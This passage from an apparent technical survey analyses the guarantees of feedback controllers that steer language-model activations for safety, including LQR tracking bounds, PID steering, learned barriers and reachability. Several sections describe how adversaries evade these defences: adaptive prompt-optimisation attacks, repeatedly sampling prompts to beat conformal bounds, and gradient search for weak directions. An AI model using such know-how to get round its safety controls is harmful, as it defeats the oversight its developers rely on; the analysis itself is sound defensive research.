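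Part of the disturbance is rounding error, which doesn't vanish as $\delta z_k$ approaches zero and so belongs with the nominal residual. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so storing an activation can change it by up to 0.4% of its length, and the arithmetic inside the layer adds more error. Rounding can also distort estimates of $L_k$. If it contributes 0.01 to the measured remainder at a deviation of 0.1, a perfectly linear layer appears to have $L_k = 2$.

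Token sampling is a different kind of disturbance. Nothing is random within a single forward pass, but Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating random token choice as a disturbance if someone extends their method to plan across tokens. In their toxicity experiments, the model sampled from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability. A tiny change in the last activation can change which token is chosen. The next forward pass then starts from a different embedding, and the new token becomes part of the context for every later pass. The change in embedding is bounded because the vocabulary is finite, but more accurate tracking does not make it smaller. Always choosing the most likely token, as they did in their jailbreaking experiments, removes the randomness, but a tiny change in the last activation can still switch the token and cause the same jump in embedding.

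To apply methods that need a fixed limit on the disturbance, an engineer can replace the remainder by its largest value within some radius $h$. Take $\rho = 0.8$, $L = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and no initial error. The disturbance is then at most $0.1 + 0.05\,h^2$, which keeps the trajectory error below $0.5 + 0.25\,h^2$. This bound is 2.75 for $h = 3$ and 0.59 for $h = 0.6$. Both are valid because the error stays within the assumed radius, but the more cautious choice, $h = 3$, makes the bound nearly five times as large. For $h = 0.5$ the formula gives 0.56, which exceeds the radius, so the argument does not establish a bound.

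### How the test worked

The published test of Theorem 4.2 has five steps:

1. Sample $N$ nominal trajectories, each from a single prompt, and linearise the model around each one.
2. For each nominal trajectory, draw another prompt at random and let an LQR controller with full feedback pull its activations toward that trajectory.
3. At every layer of the resulting rollout, measure the error $\delta z_k$ and the remainder $\hat r_k$, and compute $\hat L_k$ as twice the length of the remainder divided by the square of the error's length.
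4. Use the largest $\hat L_k$ among the $N$ rollouts as the constant for layer $k$.
5. Insert these constants into the theorem and compare the bound with the errors of 10 rollouts.

The plots use the scaled Lyapunov norm described earlier.

On Gemma-2-2B, the bound held at every layer of the 10 rollouts. Skifstad and colleagues report the same for two other models and describe those models' bounds as contracting. Dividing the plotted errors and bounds by activation length doesn't affect whether a bound holds, but it can affect whether the curve falls. If activations grow tenfold over the layers while the error doubles, the plotted error drops by 80%.

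They then repeated the test with harder inputs on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. In one version the controller had to track the trajectory of a code prompt from a Japanese input, and in the other the inputs were jailbreak prompts. The linearisation error grew and the bound became looser, but the actual tracking error stayed stable.

Stable tracking on such prompts supports the controller more than the bound, because the explanation implies that $L_k$ was larger on the harder prompts. Constants fixed beforehand on ordinary prompts would have given a tighter bound than the new prompts justified. The jailbreak prompts were also designed to elicit harmful text, whereas an attack on the bound would try to produce a large remainder.

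### A sample maximum is too small

The theorem needs an $L_k$ that covers every activation in a neighbourhood of the nominal one. Apart from measurement error, the largest value in a sample can't exceed the true constant and may be smaller. If a new rollout comes from the same source as the $N$ sampled ones, each of the $N+1$ rollouts is equally likely to have the largest $\hat L_k$ at a given layer, so the new one exceeds the sampled maximum with probability $1/(N+1)$. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with its own maximum, so with $N = 100$ the chance that a new rollout exceeds at least one of them could be as high as 26%. The bound may still hold when a constant is exceeded, because it has slack elsewhere, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

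The paper doesn't give a value for $N$ or state whether the 10 plotted rollouts were separate from those used to estimate $L_k$, though the public code should show whether they were. If the same rollouts were used for both, the bound could not have failed, assuming that each rollout's bound uses its own matrices, residuals and initial error, or larger ones. Every remainder would be within its limit by the definition of $L_k$, and the rest of the proof is the triangle inequality. The plots would then only check the code and show how loose the bound is.

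The description is also unclear about which deviations were used on the right-hand side of the theorem. It refers to rolling out the bound for a "given initial deviation" but gives the symbol for the deviations at all layers, $\delta z_{1:T}$. The curve is a prediction only if the calculation used just the deviation at the first layer. If it used the measured deviations at every layer, a falling curve doesn't show that the recursion settles.

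A third ambiguity is whether the remainder was calculated from one layer map or two. Its definition compares two outputs of the same map, but the rollout and the nominal trajectory come from different prompts and therefore have different maps. If the calculation compared outputs from different prompts, $\hat L_k$ also includes the nominal residual and the Jacobian mismatch. For example, a linear layer with a residual of 0.1 and a deviation of 1 would then have $\hat L_k = 0.2$. At a deviation of 0.1, the disturbance bound computed from this constant would be 0.001, but the actual disturbance would still be 0.1.

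### What ten rollouts can show

Suppose the 10 rollouts were independent of the estimate and the bound was a real prediction. If the true rate of violations is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 10 rollouts is $(1-p)^{10}$. This chance falls to 5% at $p = 0.26$, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 26%. The 26 layers of a rollout don't count as separate trials because each layer's error carries over to the next.

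| Violation rate to rule out | Rollouts needed without a violation |
|---|---|
| 26% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A violation rate of 1% per token would still be high for a model that writes 100-token answers. If violations were independent between tokens, 63% of those answers would contain at least one. Rollouts take little time, so a test with several thousand would be feasible on a model of this size.

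Even a much larger test of the same design would provide little evidence about the behavioural results, because it uses full feedback instead of A-LQR's feature-only rule and linearises around a single prompt's activations instead of an average. It also steers activations toward values that some prompt produces naturally, so the sampled errors may not include the directions and distances that matter when a user raises $\lambda$ to 2.5. A relevant test would run the feature-only rule at the settings from the toxicity experiments, estimate every constant on one set of prompts, and count violations of the corrected setpoint bound on another.

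### Overestimating the constant with a stated probability

To estimate $L_k$, Skifstad and colleagues recommend a method from *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) that tends to overestimate the constant. Knuth, Chou and colleagues needed it to plan safe movements for a simulated drone and a robot arm whose true dynamics were unknown.

The method estimates a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a given domain. For a language model, it would be applied to the layer's Jacobian, since a Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian over a ball is a valid $L_k$ there. The engineer draws many random pairs of points, records the largest ratio, and repeats this to collect a set of maxima. Extreme value theory predicts the shape of their distribution. If the true constant is finite and the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which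 has an upper endpoint, that endpoint is the constant. The engineer fits the distribution, checks the fit with a statistical test, and adds a margin to the estimated endpoint. A margin of 1.6 standard errors is meant to give an overestimate with 95% probability.

Covering many layers at once widens the margin only a little. To be 95% sure of all 26 constants in Gemma-2-2B, an engineer needs to be about 99.8% sure of each, which takes a margin of 2.9 standard errors.

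The probability in this guarantee refers to the random pairs used for the estimate. If the estimate exceeds the true constant, it is valid at every point of the domain, including any point an adversary chooses. That is much stronger than a statement about typical prompts, but an adversary can still get around it by leaving the domain. In robotics the planner can prevent this, and Knuth and colleagues have their planner aim only for points at least one error bound inside the edge of the trusted region. But a steering controller doesn't choose the user's prompt. The layer map also depends on the prompt, so the domain would have to include the activations of all the earlier tokens as well as the final one.

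In high dimensions, the largest ratio found among random pairs can also be far below the true constant. Knuth and colleagues note that their stated probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per maximum. Suppose a layer with 2,304-dimensional activations bends only along one direction $w$, with a true constant of 1. For a random pair of points, the ratio equals the share of their difference that lies along $w$, which is typically about $1/48$. Among 10,000 random pairs, the largest ratio is usually around 0.08. The fitted curve would have to extrapolate from near 0.08 to an endpoint at 1, and a small error in its shape would change the estimated endpoint a lot. An attacker can find $w$ by following gradients, and a defender can run the same search. This would give a much better estimate than random pairs, but the largest value found is still only a lower limit on the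 true constant.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction replaces the worst-case bound with one that holds for the next prompt with a chosen probability. Suppose an engineer runs 99 calibration prompts, records the largest setpoint error in each run, and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. The largest error on a new prompt will then be within the threshold with probability at least 90%, whatever the distribution of errors. This assumes only that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering all 100, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. Prompts drawn independently from one source satisfy this assumption.

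This procedure needs no Jacobians or curvature constants, and it applies directly to the rule that A-LQR runs. Anyone who needs a guarantee only for prompts from the calibration source can therefore do without the tracking theorem. The theorem adds to that guarantee only if its constants hold beyond the calibration source.

Skifstad and colleagues plan to use conformal prediction for a narrower purpose, bounding the error from compressing their matrices. They cite Srinivasan and colleagues, whose version is designed for situations where the new data differ from the calibration data. It gives each calibration example a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the current situation. The guarantee for a single step is

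$$\Pr[\text{error within the threshold}] \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_i \tilde w_i\,D_i .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the engineer's target failure rate, and $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of example $i$. $D_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if example $i$ and the new one swap places, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Under exchangeability, every $D_i$ is zero.

For a plan of several steps, the failure probabilities add up. Srinivasan and colleagues plan 15 steps ahead and allow each step a failure rate of $0.1/15$. Limiting the total to 5% over 26 layers would leave about 0.19% for each layer. The threshold is then infinite unless there are at least 519 calibration prompts with equal weights, or more if the weights are unequal. Even with enough prompts, a new prompt far from all the calibration data can make the threshold infinite, which is valid but gives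 no finite bound.

The sum over $D_i$ is the weak point, because nobody can compute it without knowing the new distribution. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the distribution of errors changes at most in proportion to distance, which is plausible for a car that drives onto a slightly different surface. But in the attention example from the previous section, two prompts had identical final-token activations and slopes of 1.01 and 2, so a distance computed from that activation would be zero even though the layers behave very differently.

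The bound gives no guarantee if the new prompt comes from a source that has no overlap with the calibration data. Every $D_i$ is then 1, and the lower limit on the probability is $\tilde w_{\text{new}} - \alpha$, where $\tilde w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight reserved for the new example. A finite threshold requires this weight to be at most $\alpha$, so the lower limit is zero or less.

An attacker can get around the guarantee using only ordinary prompts, because it assumes that the new prompt is chosen independently of how the controller performs on it. If 1% of ordinary prompts exceed the threshold, someone who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The average failure rate can also be low even when the controller nearly always fails on a particular type of prompt.

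In simulations of a car with four state variables, the one-step errors stayed inside the calibrated region more than 99.33% of the time, as intended, while the car remained where it had training data. When the car left that area, the errors at first fell outside the predicted region and returned to it only as the controller collected new measurements. A simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables completed 8 of 10 flights with the method and 4 of 10 with a planner that ignored model error. This kind of adaptation works for a vehicle that can keep its distance from obstacles while it learns. But a jailbreak may succeed with a single answer, and the model has already given that answer by the time the resulting errors enter the calibration data.

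## What other feedback controllers guarantee

The LQR bound is hard to use largely because it limits the error of a whole activation vector. Other controllers track something simpler, such as an average over many prompts, one number per token, membership in a set, or the height of a robot's arm. Their theorems require less information about the layers, but most of them also guarantee less.

### PID steering and the average error

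A PID controller adds up three corrections. The proportional term is a multiple of the current error, the integral term a multiple of the sum of past errors, and the derivative term a multiple of the latest change. Nguyen and colleagues use the difference in means at layer $k$ as the error $E_k$. The steering vector is

$$u_k = k_P E_k + k_I\sum_{j<k}E_j + k_D\,(E_k - E_{k-1}).$$

The method is open-loop control when applied to a user's prompt, but its sequential version uses feedback during calibration. The engineer steers the unwanted prompts at one layer, measures the average error that remains at the next layer, and computes the next vector from that error. A non-sequential version measures all the errors on unsteered runs, so the theorems about feedback don't apply to it.

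Linearising each layer at the wanted prompts' activations and averaging over the prompts gives

$$E_{k+1} = \bar A_k\,(E_k - u_k) + w_k ,$$

where $\bar A_k$ is the average Jacobian. The disturbance $w_k$ has two parts. One arises because prompts with larger errors may also have larger Jacobians. If two prompts have errors of 2 and 0 and their layers multiply errors by 1.2 and 1.0, the average error after the layer is 1.2, while the average factor times the average error is only 1.1. The other part is the average of the remainders. Since PID steering adds its vector before the layer runs, these remainders depend on the input as well as the error.

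With proportional control alone, let $M$ be the largest norm of any $\bar A_k$, let $W$ be the largest length of any $w_k$, and set $q = M\,|1-k_P|$. If $q < 1$, then

$$\lVert E_k\rVert \le q^{\,k-1}\lVert E_1\rVert + \frac{W}{1-q} .$$

Control theorists call this property input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the initial error fades and the size of the disturbance limits the remaining error. For $M = 1.1$ the condition allows any $k_P$ between 0.09 and 1.91, but for $M = 3$ it allows only values between 0.67 and 1.33. Contraction is fastest at $k_P = 1$, which means adding the whole difference in means. The theorem assumes that $W$ is finite but doesn't give its value. Because $w_k$ contains remainders, computing $W$ would require curvature constants and, as before, a check that the errors stay where those constants hold.

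Proportional control leaves an offset because its input vanishes when the error does, and then nothing opposes the disturbance. An integral term can keep pushing at zero error because it remembers earlier ones. Suppose that every layer multiplies the error by 1.1 and adds a disturbance of 0.1, and that the error starts at 1. With $k_P = 0.5$, $k_I = 0.1$ and $k_D = 0.2$, the error develops as follows:

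| Layers | Proportional only | With integral | With integral and derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.23 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| 26 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The integral term removes the offset, but first it overshoots by as much as the offset itself. "Steady state" describes a limit in which the Jacobians and disturbances stop changing, which never happens across a transformer's layers. If the disturbance in the example grew by 0.02 at every layer, the integral term would always lag behind it and leave an error of about 0.18. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of variation leaves some error.

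The stability condition for the integral term is $q + M k_I < 1$. The published proof has a sign error in a characteristic polynomial (the constant term should be $q - Mk_I$), and the condition is not sufficient in general. For a layer factor of −0.5 with $k_P = 0$ and $k_I = 0.1$, the left side is 0.55, so the condition holds, yet the error grows by about 3% per layer. This does not happen when the factor is constant and positive. Negative factors are probably uncommon, since a layer adds to a copy of its input and would have to subtract more than the whole copy in some direction. But the theorem covers them, and the stability theorem for the full PID controller starts from the same result.

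According to another theorem, derivative action never enlarges the first overshoot. The proof assumes that, just before the peak, the controllers with and without the derivative term have the same error and the same accumulated sum. In the example they don't, and the derivative term raises the peak from 0.226 to 0.237.

The experimental results look stronger than these proofs. On a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B, the error under proportional control levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed this offset after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. The plots show only the component of the error along the initial average error, so an error in another direction would not appear. Removing the offset had a modest effect on text. On Gemma-2-2B, a sequential proportional method reduced the toxicity rate from 4.17% to 0.68%,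 and PID reduced it to 0.51%, each with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

### What an average leaves open for one prompt

Even a perfect bound on $E_k$ would permit large errors on individual prompts. Write $\tilde e_k$ for the amount by which one prompt's error differs from the average, and $A_k^p$ for that prompt's Jacobian. Apart from that prompt's own remainder, subtracting the average equation from the prompt's own gives

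$$\tilde e_{k+1} = A_k^p\,\tilde e_k + (A_k^p - \bar A_k)(E_k - u_k) - w_k .$$

The input $u_k$ contains no information about $\tilde e_k$, so the controller does not shrink it. For example, if two prompts have errors of 1.5 and 0.5, their layers both multiply errors by 1.1, and $k_P = 1$, the average error is zero after the first layer and stays there. But the individual errors are 0.55 and −0.55 after the first layer, and about 6 and −6 after 26 layers.

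A new prompt also has no paired example of the wanted behavior against which to measure its error. The bound applies to the calibration set, and extending it to a user's prompt requires a separate argument that the prompt resembles that set.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

A bound for one forward pass doesn't account for how the text a model generates affects its later activations. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) analyse feedback from token to token instead of from layer to layer. Their controller, CLABS, steers at a single layer with a fixed vector. It controls only whether the current token is steered, with a limit on the share of tokens it may steer.

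The tracked quantity is the token's alignment $y_t$, a dot product with the wanted direction measured in standard deviations from a calibration average. For a setpoint $y^*$, the error is $e_t = y^* - y_t$. A leaky integral $s_t = (1-\theta)s_{t-1} + \theta e_t$ gradually forgets old errors, and CLABS steers with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + c_P e_t + c_I s_t ,$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The analysis assumes that alignment responds linearly:

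$$y_{t+1} = \phi\,y_t + (1-\phi)\,y_0 + g\,m_t + \text{noise}.$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steers token $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi$ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, $y_0$ is the level without steering, and $g$ is the effect of one steered token. The noise must have a mean of zero whatever came before, and a bounded variance. The loop is then stable if

$$0 \le \phi - g c_P < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le g c_I < \frac{(2-\theta)(1+\phi-g c_P)}{\theta} .$$

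Under these conditions the expected error converges and its variance stays bounded. Once $\phi$ and $g$ have been estimated, checking any choice of gains takes two lines of arithmetic, which is far easier than finding curvature constants for 26 layers.

The experiments used $c_P = 1$ and $c_I = \theta = 0.2$. With these gains, the second condition hardly matters and the first becomes $g \le \phi$. If half of the alignment carries over, the first condition lets a steered token raise the next token's alignment by at most half a standard deviation. This is stricter than necessary, because the exact test for these gains allows $g$ up to about 1.47.

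Clipping is a more serious gap, because the theorem applies only while the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. With $c_P = 1$, a change in error of one standard deviation covers that entire range. If alignment under steering is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38% of tokens fall inside the range. Clipping doesn't let alignment grow without limit, since the linear model with $\phi < 1$ stays bounded on average under any pattern of steering. The stability theorem therefore mainly rules out persistent oscillation.

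The leaky integral reduces the offset but doesn't remove it. With $\phi = 0.5$, $g = 0.4$, $y^* = 0.75$, $y_0 = 0$ and $p_0 = 0.3$, the expected error settles at 0.28 under proportional control and at 0.26 with the integral term. This comparison holds $p_0$ fixed, but the experiments recalibrate it for each choice of gains to meet the budget. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore don't use the theorem to predict which controller works best.

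In the paper's test on Gemma-2-2B with half of the tokens steered, choosing those tokens at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, proportional feedback lowered it by 0.21, and the full controller lowered it by 0.24. The paper describes its stability result as "not a worst-case guarantee for the full nonlinear decoding process". The assumption that noise averages to zero would alone prevent such a guarantee, because a prompt written to pull the text in one direction produces disturbances that don't average to zero.

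### Linear safe sets

For many safety purposes an exact setpoint is unnecessary, and it is enough for the activation to stay out of a bad region. Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, LiSeCo, defines that region with a linear probe, a classifier that estimates the probability of unwanted text from an activation $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z + c)})$. An activation is allowed if the estimate is at most a chosen $p$. When it is higher, the shortest correction is

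$$z' = z - \Big(w\cdot z + c - \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big)\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2} .$$

For $w = (3,4)$ and $c = 0$, the activation $(0.2,\,0.35)$ has an estimated probability of 88%. Reaching 10% requires subtracting about $(0.50,\,0.67)$. Like the clamp described earlier, this correction is exact for any prompt and any layer.

The guaranteed probability is the probe's estimate, which may differ from how often the model goes on to write unwanted text. A probe that is well calibrated on ordinary activations can lose its calibration under steering, which moves every activation that fails the test to the same reading. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the guarantee is local and doesn't address stability over long outputs.

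### Learned barriers

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace the flat boundary with a curved one. They train a small neural network $b$ on activations from safe and unsafe responses, and define the safe set as the activations $z$ with $b(z) \ge 0$. The labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response is labeled unsafe, including any harmless opening words.

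Such a function can serve as a control barrier function, a standard tool for keeping robots out of obstacles. In continuous time, if $u$ is the velocity of the state, the controller enforces

$$\nabla b(z)\cdot u + \alpha\,b(z) \ge 0 .$$

Deep inside the safe set, $b$ may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, on the boundary it must not fall, and outside the set it must rise. The safe set is therefore forward invariant.

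BarrierSteer treats the activations of successive tokens at one layer as positions along a path, since a language model has no velocity. When an activation $z_t$ is unsafe, the method finds the step $u$ closest to the actual step $z_t - z_{t-1}$ among those that satisfy the condition, and replaces $z_t$ with $z_{t-1} + u$. For a single barrier, a formula gives $u$ directly, and the correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2-1.5B.

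The theorem guarantees only that the safe set is "locally" forward invariant. If $b$ is linear and the previous activation was safe, the corrected activation is always safe too, but this can fail when $b$ is curved. For example, take $b(x,y) = y + x^2$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the value used in the main experiments. Suppose the previous activation is $(1.1,\,-1)$, which is safe with $b = 0.21$, and the next is $(0,\,-1)$, where $b = -1$. The gradient at $(0,\,-1)$ is $(0,1)$, so the condition only requires the second coordinate of the step to be at least 0.01. The corrected activation is $(0,\,-0.99)$, which is still unsafe, with $b = -0.99$.

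The approximation fails because the step was large compared with the curvature of the boundary. Tran and colleagues assume that the motion is nearly linear over one step, but neighbouring tokens can represent very different words, so we should expect large steps. Recovery from an unsafe start can also be slow. With a linear barrier, if the previous activation had $b = -0.5$ and the next has $b = -1$, the correction only has to raise $b$ to −0.49.

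Engineers can train separate barriers for separate risks and merge them with

$$B(z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_j e^{-\kappa\,b_j(z)} .$$

$B$ is never larger than the smallest $b_j$, so $B \ge 0$ implies that every barrier is satisfied. But $B$ can be negative even when no barrier is violated, so the controller sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. For example, with $\kappa = 100$ and 14 barriers all at 0.02, $B$ is −0.006. In a test with 14 categories of harm, the merged barrier reduced harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%, while single barriers reduced them to 4.7% on average.

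The theorem is stated entirely in terms of the learned function $b$, so it can still hold when the model gives a harmful answer, provided the answer passes only through activations with $b \ge 0$. Two sets of attack tests suggest how much this matters. One used nine known attack methods that also supplied the training data, though with different harmful requests. The other used an adaptive attack, absent from training, that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

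| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

On Gemma, the known attacks have a success rate of zero, but the adaptive attack still succeeds about half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. The adaptive attack may have found harmful answers inside the learned set, or the one-step correction may have failed to reach the set. The theorem allows both possibilities, and the success rates aren't enough to tell which occurred.

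Raising $\alpha$ to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cuts the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%, but it also raises refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowers accuracy on a general knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the barriers capturing the intended property. They also state that the guarantees cover activations and are not a strict worst-case guarantee for text.

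### Looking further ahead

A barrier trained on current activations can react too late if the model is already committed to a harmful continuation. Reachability analysis handles this by asking which states lead to failure later. Let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative in the failure region. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the path ahead of it:

$$V(z_t) = \min\big(\ell(z_t),\,V(z_{t+1})\big) .$$

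If the margins of the next three tokens are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the value at the first token is already −0.2, even though its own margin is 0.8. When a controller can act, $V$ is calculated assuming the best available action at each step, so a negative value means that no choice of actions can avoid failure. With an exact $V$, a controller can wait until the value approaches zero and then intervene just enough to keep the value positive.

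*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to the hidden states of language models. It learns the value function from data and uses it to warn of unsafe text several tokens in advance and to steer away from it. Exact reachability would give a much stronger guarantee than a one-step barrier, but computing it means searching a space with thousands of dimensions over all possible continuations. A learned value function can miss a harmful continuation that its training data didn't contain, so the guarantee again depends on what the network has learned.

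### Robot models: tracking behaviour that a sensor can measure

All the controllers above track something inside the model. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* instead tracks the height or speed of a robot arm that the steered model controls. The error is the target height or speed minus the measured one, and the target height is twice the arm's initial height. A PID controller turns this error into a single number, which replaces the activations of ten neurons associated with motion.

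Controlling a quantity like speed requires feedback from outside the model. The model computes each action from the current observation alone, but speed depends on several time steps, so no single forward pass contains it.

On the simulated LIBERO tasks, the unsteered model succeeded 71.4% of the time. Strong fixed steering reduced success to as low as 1.8%, while PID control kept it close to the unsteered level. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for both steering and task success, succeeded 73.9% of the time when steering height and 76.1% when steering speed.

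A proven limit on this tracking error would apply directly to behaviour, with no need to relate activations to outputs. But proving one would require a model of the arm, the objects and every collision between them. The PID design has no stability analysis and relies instead on cautious gains and an experimentally chosen cap of 20 on the controller's output. The cap can cause windup, in which the integral term keeps accumulating error that the capped output can't remove. If a task requires the arm to stay low for a while, the steering may then remain too strong afterwards.

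Text has no equivalent of a height sensor. A toxicity classifier could be used instead, but a bound on its score would be only as informative as the classifier.

### How the guarantees compare

| Controller | Tracked quantity | Model of the system | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, Skifstad and colleagues | Whole activation at each layer, for one prompt and one token | Linearised layers plus a remainder | Worst-case limit on the error | Full feedback, and curvature constants that hold wherever the errors go |
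| PID steering, Nguyen and colleagues | Error averaged over calibration prompts, at each layer | Averaged linearised layers plus a disturbance | Fading initial error plus a term set by the disturbance | A bounded disturbance; the integral condition needs repair |
| CLABS, Eshraghi and colleagues | Alignment of successive tokens at one layer | Linear response of one number, with random noise | Expected error converges and its variance is bounded | Zero-mean noise, and steering probabilities that are never clipped |
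| LiSeCo, Cheng and Amo Alonso | Position relative to a flat boundary | None needed for the correction | The probe's estimated probability is at most $p$ | A probe that stays accurate on steered activations |
| BarrierSteer, Tran and colleagues | Membership in a learned set | Successive tokens as a smooth path | Local forward invariance | A correct learned boundary, and small steps between tokens |
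| Latent reachability, Karnik and Bansal | Lowest safety margin still to come | Value function learned from data | Failure is avoidable from any state with positive value, if the function is exact | Training data that covers the harmful continuations |
| Robot steering, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Measured height or speed | None | Simulated task results in place of a proven bound | Test tasks that resemble real use |

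## From a tracking bound to a claim about behaviour

A safety claim about a chatbot concerns the text it writes, but the theorems about language models in the table above concern activations. To conclude from the LQR bound that a model won't write toxic text, we have to infer the concept from the feature strength, the next token from the activation, and the whole answer from single tokens. Any of these inferences can fail even if the tracking is perfect.

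### From a feature to a concept

The setpoint bound would hold for a random unit vector as well as for a toxicity direction, because its proof uses only the length of $v_k$. Experiments are needed to determine whether the dot product with $v_k$ is related to a concept such as toxicity, and the answer varies by concept.

Skifstad and colleagues steered a model toward football and churches at the same time, with the same $\lambda$ for both. Another language model judged how many continuations of "Once upon a time" were relevant to each concept:

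| $\lambda$ | Football | Church |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

Without the feature strengths that the controller reached, we can't tell from these figures whether it tracked the church setpoint poorly or the feature is only weakly linked to the text. Clamping the feature exactly at the setpoint would rule out poor tracking. In the refusal tests, too, the model could stop refusing without showing the intended behaviour.

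A much larger test suggests that weak links are common. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts, generating about 1.4 million responses. They used fixed vectors at a single layer, at many strengths. A judge model counted a response as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the concept. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23%, depending on the model and method. These rates appear to pool all the strengths, so a well-chosen strength would do better, but success stayed low over the whole range. It rose with strength and then fell, because weakly steered responses often ignored the concept and strongly steered ones were often incoherent.

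Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to induce, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for intermediate concepts such as asking a clarifying question. The low rates for surface features are a problem for anyone who wants a verifiable claim, because a simple program can check for capital letters but not for a caring tone.

### From an activation to the next token

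After the last layer, the model normalises the final activation and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score $\ell_i$, called a logit. The probability of token $i$ is $e^{\ell_i}$ divided by the sum of these exponentials over the vocabulary.

If a tracking error moves every logit by at most $\eta$, each exponential changes by a factor between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$, so the ratio of two tokens' probabilities changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. The same limit applies to the probability of any token or set of tokens, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax each change by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. For example, if the nominal activation gives a set of forbidden words a probability of 0.1% and $\eta = 0.35$, their probability at the actual activation is at most about 0.2%.

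Obtaining $\eta$ takes a few constants. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the final normalisation turns an activation $x$ into $\sqrt d\, g\odot x/\lVert x\rVert$, where $g$ holds learned scale factors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the formula omits the tiny constant in the divisor. Let $s$ be the length of the nominal final activation and $\bar e_T$ the bound on the trajectory error there, in Euclidean length. The error can turn the activation by at most an angle $\theta$ with $\sin\theta = \bar e_T/s$. Two unit vectors at that angle are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, which is at most $1.04\,\bar e_T/s$ as long as $\bar e_T \le s/2$. If $\omega$ is the largest length of any row $g\odot w_i$, then

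$$\eta = 1.04\,\sqrt d\;\omega\,\frac{\bar e_T}{s} .$$

An engineer can read $g$ and the rows $w_i$ from the model's weights and compute $\omega$ exactly. Only $\bar e_T$ depends on the tracking theorem. For Gemma-2-2B, $\sqrt d$ is 48. With an invented value of $\omega = 1$, the formula gives:

| Error as a share of activation length | $\eta$ | Largest change in a probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
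| 10% | 5.0 | over 20,000-fold |
| 1% | 0.50 | 2.7-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.1-fold |

So a bound on the tracking error usefully limits the next token only if it is around 1% of the activation's length or less. Storing an activation in 16 bits can alone change it by 0.4% of its length, which already allows a factor of 1.5.

If a controller kept every prompt's final activation within 1% of one nominal activation, the model would predict almost the same next token whatever the user asked. A model that answers different questions differently must have large errors relative to any single trajectory, so a bound tight enough to constrain the next token needs a separate nominal trajectory for each prompt. The obvious candidate is the unsteered run of the same prompt. A small error would then show only that steering changed little, which limits side effects but doesn't prevent any harmful text that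 the unsteered model would have written.

The setpoint bound cannot replace the trajectory bound in this calculation, because activations with the same setpoint error can produce different logits. With the feature direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the activations $(2,1)$ and $(3.6,\,-0.2)$ both have a feature strength of 2, so their setpoint errors are equal. Leaving normalisation aside, a token with the output row $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ has a logit of 1 at the first activation and 3 at the second. Its odds relative to a token whose logit stays the same are therefore 7.4 times as high at the second activation.

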